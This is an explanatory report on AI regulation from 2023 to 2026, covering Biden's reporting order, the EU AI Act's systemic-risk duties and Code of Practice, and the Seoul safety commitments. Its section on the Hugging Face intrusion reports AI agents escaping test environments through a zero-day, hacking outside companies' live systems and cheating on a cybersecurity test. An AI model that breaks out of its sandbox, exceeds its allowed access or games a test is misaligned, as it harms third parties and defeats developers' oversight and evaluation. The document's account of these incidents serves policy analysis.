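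The science office published its screening framework in April 2024. In May 2025, Trump issued an order on the safety of biological research that directed the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, so the idea of screening outlasted Biden's order.

### Was it lawful, and was the threshold sensible?

Ashley Mehra, a law student writing for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, made the fullest legal objection in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025). Mehra argues from the wording of the Act, which lets the president collect information only as needed to administer it. The Act serves "national defense", which Congress defined to include military and energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents had used it for tangible shortages, from minerals in the 1950s to ventilators in 2020, and AI was not in short supply. Mehra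 concludes that Biden was gathering material for future regulation, which the Act does not authorise. Courts might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which they hesitate to read a general phrase in a statute as permission for a measure of great economic or political importance. Some Republicans in Congress also called the order a misuse of the Act.

BIS argued in its proposal that the link to defence was direct because makers of aircraft, missiles and security software were building AI into their products. It said the government therefore needed to know which models existed, whether they were reliable, and whether a hostile state could steal or sabotage them. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the Act contains many separate powers, some potentially broad. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight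 of Frontier AI Models* ranks the Act among the most promising existing powers over frontier models, but says robust oversight would almost certainly need new legislation.

Mehra's case is weakest where it attributes aims such as preventing discrimination and labelling AI content to the reporting duty. Those aims come from the order's opening sections, while section 4.2 covers bioweapons, software flaws and stolen weights. Mehra also accepts that a president could make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, provided the order named specific threats, and section 4.2 is fairly close to that. The objection is stronger against the proposed rule, because a quarterly report with no end date is hard to describe as a study of an industry. No court ruled on the question while the order stood, and in 2026 Lawfare still found it hard to say whether a president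 could require models to be vetted under the Act.

Others objected to the reliance on computing thresholds, including Omaar (2024) in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Morrison Foerster expected some developers to build models just under the thresholds, as Nvidia had once designed chips to fall just below an export limit. BIS could answer in part that only large, wealthy companies crossed the thresholds and that it would update them as the technology advanced. Crossing a threshold also led only to a questionnaire, so the developer of a harmless model caught by mistake would lose some staff time. Mehra thought such disclosures would slow American companies in a race with China, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 330 hours a year. The thresholds would still have missed a dangerous model trained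 on less compute, because its developer would not have had to report it.

### The rescission of 20 January 2025

Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, and the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* lists it as item (ggg) among rescinded orders. He also froze unfinished regulations, which halted both Commerce proposals. Later that week, in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the order. The reporting duty had lasted just under a year from the date of the survey, and it is not in force as of December 2026.

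Work that agencies had finished mostly stayed in place. IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* quotes an industry lobbyist, Shaundra Watson, who expected completed reports and recommendations to remain unless agencies replaced them. The US AI Safety Institute, later renamed, also survived because Commerce had created it under its own long-standing powers. Trump also left Biden's January 2025 order on building data centres in place on his first day, but he revoked it that July.

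Trump ended the duty with just his signature. A final regulation would have taken longer to undo because Commerce would ordinarily have had to publish a repeal and take comments, and only Congress could have repealed a statute. Congress had passed neither a reporting law nor a licensing law. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* links Congress's difficulty in legislating to the states' decision to write their own rules.

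Trump withdrew the instruction to question AI developers but left the Act's power to collect information unchanged, so a later president could order a similar survey. His own Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 repeats some of the tasks in Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but makes participation voluntary for companies. The threshold of 10^26 operations became more secure in state law. CSIS traces the high compute thresholds in later state bills to Biden's order.

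## The European Union's duties for the largest models, from negotiation in 2023 to enforcement in 2026

Unlike President Biden's reporting duty, the EU's duties for the largest models come from a statute, the AI Act, so no single official can revoke them. The Act also requires more of developers, who must test these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. By early December 2026 the European Commission had questioned several developers and fined none.

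### How a law about uses came to cover models

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, put strict conditions on "high-risk" ones such as hiring and border control, and left most others unregulated. A model that could write an essay, a computer program or a recipe fitted none of these categories, and the proposal had no rules for it.

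The member states were the first to try to fill the gap. In December 2022 the Council, which represents their governments, proposed letting the Commission extend some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. The Council adopted this position six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so drafting had begun well before the release. The European Parliament went further on 14 June 2023, when it voted to put separate duties on developers of "foundation models", its term for large models trained on broad data. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and register their models in an EU database. Parliament set no size threshold, so the duties would have been the same for a fairly small model as for GPT-4.

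That autumn, negotiators moved towards a tiered scheme, with heavier duties only for the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy objected, arguing in a joint paper in November that the Act should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and that developers should follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France and Germany each had a company to protect, since Mistral and Aleph Alpha were trying to catch up with American firms and lobbied against the rules. The counter-argument was that, without duties on model developers, European businesses building products on someone else's model would be legally responsible for flaws they could not see or fix.

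The compromise reached in December 2023 required every developer of a general-purpose model to document it. Developers of a top tier of models with "systemic risk" would have binding duties, as Parliament wanted, and codes of practice, close to what the three governments had proposed, would spell out how to meet them. The negotiators set the threshold for the top tier at 10^25 operations. The Commission said at the time that this covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and it named no European model. President Macron still complained within days that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (Smuha, *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*).

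### How much the talk of catastrophe mattered

The Council had raised large models in 2022, and Parliament's committees had approved their text on 11 May 2023, so the extinction statement of 30 May 2023 cannot have put these models on the agenda. The risks that Parliament listed were also mostly ones that an ordinary law on product safety and civil rights would cover.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. A dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act, including its lead negotiators Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, replied in April with their own letter. They found parts of the appeal alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and they promised to include rules for foundation models in the Act.

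Recital 110 of the European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024) is the best evidence that its drafters knew the Bletchley summit's account of the danger. It refers to international concern about "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", the same words that appear in the Bletchley Declaration, which came about five weeks before the deal on the Act. The recital also mentions help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Recitals explain a law but create no duties of their own.

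The warnings helped shape which risks the top tier of the chapter on general-purpose models would cover, but they were probably not the reason for the chapter itself. They are also not the only explanation for having a top tier. Its high threshold spared European companies, which made the deal easier for France and Germany to accept.

### Which models fall in the top tier

In the annotated text of the European Union's *Article 55*, a systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products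 that other companies build on the model.

Unlike the American state laws, the definition specifies no number of deaths or sum of money. This makes it broader but harder to apply, since nobody can measure a "significant impact" before a model is on the market. The European Union's *Article 51* (2024) therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can amend that threshold as algorithms and chips improve.

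A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. It must consider the criteria in an annex to the Act, which include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission can thus designate a model whose abilities come from distillation or from long computation after training, which the compute count misses, but it must justify each designation.

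The duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Companies based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU. Developers who publish their model's weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

### The four duties

All providers of general-purpose models have to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. For models with systemic risk, the European Union's *Article 55* (2024) adds four duties:

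1. Evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including red-teaming.
2. Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
3. Track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, along with possible corrective measures.
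4. Give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity.

A developer with no tests and poor security could have complied with Biden's order by reporting both. The same developer would breach the AI Act, which requires testing and adequate security. The Act doesn't go as far as the licensing that Sam Altman proposed to the US Senate in 2023, because developers need no approval before releasing a model.

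Vague wording weakens the four duties. A company and a regulator can disagree for years about what counts as "adequate" security or a sufficiently mitigated risk. Legislators left these questions to technical standards and, until those exist, to a code of practice.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Thirteen independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last is about systemic risk, and it names four risks that a developer must examine for every covered model:

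- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyber offence, meaning help with large or sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The Code lists a model's ability to improve itself or automate AI research among the possible sources of risk that developers must consider, but not as a fifth named risk. It does not mention nuclear command, because the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

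The chapter centres on the safety framework, a document in which a developer says which severe risks it tests for, at what level it acts and what it then does. A company training a model above the threshold must have its framework in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission. The framework sets out tiers of capability for each risk. For example, a model might reach one tier for biological weapons if it can guide someone with basic laboratory training through making a known pathogen. The company then tests the model, estimates the risk and compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report with its results and the reasons for its decision.

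The company writes the criteria, so it also decides how much risk is too much. This is a large concession but a defensible one, because nobody in 2025 could have written into law a reliable figure for the acceptable probability that a model helps someone start an epidemic. The AI Office can also read the company's reasoning, which no authority could demand to see when frameworks were purely voluntary.

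A developer must bring in qualified independent evaluators in addition to its own staff, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that the developer can show is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. The second is for a developer that has searched early and openly, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. That developer must then account for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second exception is understandable, because few people can test whether a model could help with nuclear weapons, and fewer have the security clearance, but it also gives companies some reason to define "suitable" narrowly.

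Under the Code, developers should protect unreleased weights at least against insiders and against outside attackers who do not work for a state.

For serious incidents, the Code turns "without undue delay" into deadlines. They run, broadly, from the moment the company learns that its model was involved:

| First report within | Type of incident |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
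| 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, the theft of model weights or a model copying itself out |
| 10 days | Death of a person |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights |

A company has longer to report a death than a cyberattack, presumably because an attack may still be spreading. It must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved.

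### Who signed, and what a signature means

The Commission published the first list of signatories on 1 August 2025. It included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two companies whose interests France and Germany had defended in 2023. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

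Meta's refusal to sign the Code did not change its legal duties, because signing affects only how a company proves that it complies. A developer may rely on the Code to show that it meets its duties. The European Union's *Article 55* (2024) requires a developer that has neither signed the Code nor followed a European standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

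The Code is voluntary, but unlike the White House commitments of 2023, it is backed by a binding duty. If a signatory takes three weeks to report a cyberattack by its model, the Commission cannot fine it for breaking the Code. The Commission would have to show a breach of the Act's duty to report without undue delay, and the company's failure to meet the five-day deadline it had accepted would be useful evidence. When the Commission sets a fine, it must also take into account the commitments a company made under the Code.

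### The year without enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Until then, it had only a partial substitute for those powers. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the AI Office planned to act on "qualified alerts" from independent scientists to assess systemic risks, despite its limited formal tools. Companies used the time to prepare. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the EU, describes supervision then as very cooperative.

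The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, delayed another part of the Act, the obligations for high-risk systems, and simplified paperwork for smaller companies. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those in education, biometrics and migration, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, apply from 2 August 2028. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

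The European Commission began enforcing the duties for the largest models on schedule, six days after the Omnibus entered into force. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers must address. So the delay affected rules against the kind of harm that Kamala Harris had described in London, but not the rules on catastrophic risk.

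### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The Commission's powers run from questions to a ban. The Chinese business outlet Yicai sets them out by article in a report by 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*:

- Documents and information (Article 91). The Commission can demand the technical file and anything else it needs to judge compliance.
- Evaluation (Article 92). It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts, and can require access to the model, including its source code. It may do so when documents were not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk.
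- Corrective measures (Article 93). It can require a company to comply with its duties or reduce a risk, and can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
- Fines (Article 101). The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, because 3% of that is €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A company can be fined even if it has caused no harm. Refusing a request for information is enough, as Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Companies can defend themselves before the Commission decides and challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

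A public authority in Europe can now, for the first time, check what a developer writes about its own model, but it may not have enough people to do so. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, and that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The two figures for the unit may reflect different dates or ways of counting, but both are small compared with the workforces of the companies it supervises.

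The AI Office can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, advises it on testing. The EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the Commission, and Anthropic has offered that agency access to its Mythos model. The AI Office has opened confidential channels for company insiders, members of the public and businesses that build on the models. Insiders may be the most valuable source, since an outside evaluator can examine a finished model but seldom learns what went wrong while the company was testing it.

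By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single contact point for market surveillance. The delay weakens enforcement against high-risk systems much more than against the largest models, which the Commission supervises itself.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Less than two weeks before the new powers began, OpenAI disclosed what Stan describes as the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test environment and attacking another company's live systems. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. Two OpenAI models, including its flagship Sol, were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that should have had no internet connection. They got online by exploiting a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. They then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform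 where developers share models and datasets, to cheat on the test.

OpenAI later said that more than 700 agents had escaped internal controls during the tests, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). It said the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. On 1 October OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations whose systems its agents might have entered.

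Other companies had similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. It blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the models connected to the internet. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test, as Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

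These incidents were small compared with a catastrophe, and nobody appears to have been hurt. They matter because loss of control had been the most speculative of the 2023 concerns. The July events fell far short of the complete loss of control that Rishi Sunak had described, but models did do something their developer had tried to prevent, in systems the developer did not own.

Benifei, who had negotiated the Act for Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a corporate blog post and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. But JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both informed EU officials of the incidents, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv story about OpenAI notifying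 the EU under the Act. Both accounts can be true if the notice came after the blog post or reached officials but not Parliament. The order of events matters legally because OpenAI had signed the Code, and a cyberattack by its own models would seem to fall under the five-day deadline.

### Whether the Act covers a model under test

The AI Act may not apply to the incidents, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model is on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* adds that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for such work. On this reading, the AI Office has no authority over what a company does with an unreleased model in its own laboratory, even if the model gets out.

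According to Faisal, Commission officials consider that the exemption no longer protects the company once an escaped agent affects people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU. The text of the Act gives this view some support. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The exception for models that a company uses purely for internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Article 2(8) itself excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, but this supports the Commission's view less than it seems to. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and nobody intended these models to leave the laboratory.

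Whether the exemption applies depends largely on which models took part. If a model was already on sale in the EU, its developer can hardly describe a later test as work done before release, and the Commission could argue that the company had failed to assess a risk of a product on the market. If no customer had yet used the model, the plain wording of the exemption favours the company. Cornelißen notes that the Commission has declined to say which of the models were available in the EU. The attack on Hugging Face happened after the duties took effect but before the Commission could enforce them, so a court may also have to decide whether the Commission can fine a company for conduct in that period.

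If the companies' reading prevails, the EU's rules on loss of control will apply only once a model is released, although the escapes of 2026 happened during testing. Developers now run their most capable models internally before releasing them, and the law would be weakest during that period.

### Information requests, and no fine by December 2026

The Commission began informally. On 31 July its officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The formal requests of 24 August covered copyright, safety and cybersecurity. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received further questions about their duties under Article 55.

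In September the European Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for the providers to "get their house in order", and he also raised the possibility of a recall. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, on whether people can still monitor what models do, and on AI that improves itself. The Commission records no outcome, but an official EU body was now discussing a concern that leaders had left out of their speeches in 2023.

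Virkkunen told the panel that the requests to the most advanced developers covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, says that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. A company could decline to answer the informal questions without penalty, but not the formal ones.

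Critics consider this too slow, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes complaints within the EU about the pace of enforcement and its resources. In the Commission's defence, its first case will set a precedent, and the companies have good lawyers and a plausible argument from the text. Losing in court over the research exemption would make every later case about testing harder for the Commission.

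On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of 6 December the Commission had announced no formal proceedings against either company, no finding of breach and no fine. The duties for the largest models are therefore at the fourth of the five steps between a warning and an enforced duty. They are binding, and the Commission can enforce them and has begun to use the mildest of its powers.

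## May 2024: the Seoul commitments, how companies kept them, and South Korea's law

The safety framework at the centre of the EU's Code of Practice began as a voluntary document. METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and Anthropic published its first version in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, which South Korea and Britain co-chaired, sixteen companies promised to write such frameworks, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to look for common limits on risk. Neither promise is legally binding. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, imposes legal duties on companies, but its fines are very small.

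### What the companies promised

Nine of the sixteen companies were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, from China. Four more joined later, apparently 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia, based on METR's lists.

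The companies' text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, repeats the eight White House promises of 2023 almost item by item and adds a safety framework. In the version that AGORA reproduces, the companies "undertake" to develop their models responsibly and to show how by publishing a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each company would set out thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it. It would also explain how it would choose and apply safeguards, and set out explicit processes to follow if a model reached a threshold.

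The EU's Code of Practice later set out much the same steps in more detail. The Seoul text mostly commits companies to putting things in writing, so a company can comply with a thin document and a very high threshold. Only one clause directly limits what companies do. They "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. But the company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and judges the result, so no outsider can trigger the clause.

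The qualifications give companies even more discretion. Home governments have a say in the thresholds "as appropriate", and companies must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks. Companies may also withhold information if sharing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Two companies' later policies on telling governments about danger show how much discretion this leaves. Google aims to share information with the authorities if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. OpenAI said in a 2026 survey that it had no written requirement to notify any external body.

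The text contains one standard that critics can use. Under its closing definitions, it should be possible to assess whether a company's thresholds "have been breached". A framework that refers only to "unacceptable" risk, without describing what would count as unacceptable, does not meet that standard.

Nobody has the power to check compliance with the commitments, and a company that breaks them faces no penalty. Computer Weekly asked Britain's technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit*). The publication had reason to ask. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release, but Politico had reported in April 2024 that three had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access.

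### What the governments promised

The ministers signed their statement on 22 May, a day after the companies' announcement. China attended the session but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). China had joined the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier. The Seoul statement was more specific than that declaration but lacked its most important non-Western signatory.

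The ministers' statement, reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), describes two capabilities that could pose severe risks. A model might meaningfully help non-state groups develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Large cyberattacks, a particular concern in the Bletchley text, are not on the list.

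The ministers' statement uses weaker verbs than the companies' commitments. The ministers "recognize" their role in setting up frameworks for managing risk and "acknowledge" their role in identifying thresholds. They "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society to define the level at which risk becomes severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. A government could send an official to one workshop on thresholds and do nothing more without breaching the statement.

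Common thresholds could still have been valuable. When each company sets its own, the strictest company bears a burden that its rivals avoid, and outsiders cannot easily compare what different companies mean by "severe". Common thresholds would also have given legislators a standard to write into law. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* called the plan a first step in a wider push for global standards.

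No agreed thresholds followed. In the March 2025 edition of its comparison, a month after the French summit, METR wrote that there was no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk. The EU's Code of Practice later left the criteria to each company. Governments have agreed more readily on compute thresholds, but those determine which developers a law covers, not how much risk is acceptable. The ministers had a fair excuse, since their own text called for more empirical data on some of the risks. But they had given themselves nine months to produce proposals, and in December 2026 companies still set the limits themselves.

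### Who published a framework

The companies' deadline was 10 February 2025, when the summit opened in Paris. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, compared what each of the sixteen original signatories had published with what it had promised. It found that ten, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic and an F to six organisations.

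Publication improved afterwards. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies. Its December 2025 edition covered twelve. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, makes it possible to sort all twenty signatories:

| What the company published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
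| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (Z.ai) |

The index is undated, but newer evidence confirms the position of two companies in the last row. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Z.ai still had not published a framework, sixteen months after the deadline. Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice, so if one of its models is large enough, the AI Office may hold a framework that the public cannot read. That would satisfy the Code but not the Seoul promise to publish one.

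Most of the companies without a framework do not have the most capable models. All the American companies at the frontier have published one, so the pledge worked best where the danger was greatest. But it did not work for every developer of strong models, since DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed it, and Z.ai signed but did not publish a framework.

### What the frameworks contain

METR broke the twelve documents down into common elements. Nine contain capability thresholds, although all twenty companies had promised them. Nine set conditions for halting deployment of a model, and eight set conditions for halting its development. Amazon, Naver and xAI have conditions only for deployment, Magic and Nvidia only for development, and Cohere for neither. The Seoul pledge covered both, but only six of the twenty signatories had put both into a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind,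 Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Six companies went further than the governments in one respect. The frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and OpenAI treat AI that automates AI research or improves itself as a danger to test for. The ministers' statement does not mention this danger.

A company can include an element and still promise very little. To measure this, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve documents for SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores each company on 65 criteria taken from the practice of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In an earlier round with the same number of criteria, 0% meant that the document did not mention a principle and 100% meant that the company had carried it out in exemplary fashion, according to Semafor's *AI risk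 management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because most used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Safeguards against loss of control were often plans for research. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

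Stelling and colleagues judged policies from 2025 by the standards of nuclear engineering, which took decades and several accidents to develop. They accept that low scores may be natural in so young a field, so they also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best score any company had achieved on each criterion. That company would score 54%, three times the median, without inventing anything new. The gap was widest in governance, where improvements such as appointing a risk officer or giving auditors a role require no scientific discovery.

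The study graded only documents, but the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause, also looks at companies' behaviour. Its July 2026 index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including tests, incidents, whistleblowing and frameworks. Institute staff gathered public documents and answers to a survey, which five of the companies completed. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew, and the institute averaged their grades.

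| Company | Signed in Seoul | Framework published | Grade for frameworks | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F |

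Signing the commitments was not, by itself, a good predictor of a company's grade. Z.ai signed and Alibaba did not, yet both received a D- for their frameworks, and Mistral, which signed, did no better than DeepSeek, which did not. When the institute asked how far companies had put their frameworks into practice, Anthropic and Meta reported that most of their policies and safeguards were in operation, but the institute cannot verify this. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which includes plans for controlling systems more capable than people.

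Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained to Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights, even though their customers can add the safety controls they need. This objection is reasonable for some indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published a document it promised.

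The Midas Project, SaferAI and the institute all ranked Anthropic first but found even its work mediocre. Their agreement is less significant than it seems, because the institute took its indicators and much of its evidence on frameworks from SaferAI. METR invented the type of document it compares. None of the four is a regulator, and all rely mainly on what companies choose to disclose.

### How companies weakened their pledges

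In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the Future of Life Institute, this version replaced binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. These include considering a pause in development and deployment. The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached a danger threshold. Some of the companies made a pause depend on what their competitors do.

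The companies can argue that if one careful developer stops and the others continue, somebody else will release the dangerous model a few months later, and the careful developer will have less influence over what happens next. But the Seoul pledge made no exception for this case, and its value lay in each company's promise to stop at its own threshold whatever the others did. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind expressed support, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. They did not define what would start such a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

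Standards can also weaken without anyone announcing a change. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure a model's risk against what competitors already offer. If one company releases a model that gives some help with weapons, a second can argue that its own equally helpful model adds no risk, and a third can then cite both models. The total risk grows even though each decision looks defensible.

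It is unclear whether Anthropic broke its Seoul promise. Under the commitments, the companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", may evolve if the companies explain their reasons publicly. Read literally, this allows a company to revise even the pledge not to develop or deploy, which is in paragraph IV, if it does so publicly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them since February 2026. A critic who wants to hold Anthropic to its policy first has to establish which version applied at the time.

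### A text that legislators could use

A defender of the commitments can concede all this and still argue that their main effect was on legislation. By 2025 legislators could look at a dozen documents with the same basic parts: thresholds, tests, safeguards, security for model weights, and rules on who decides. They could require companies to have such a document without settling the technical questions themselves.

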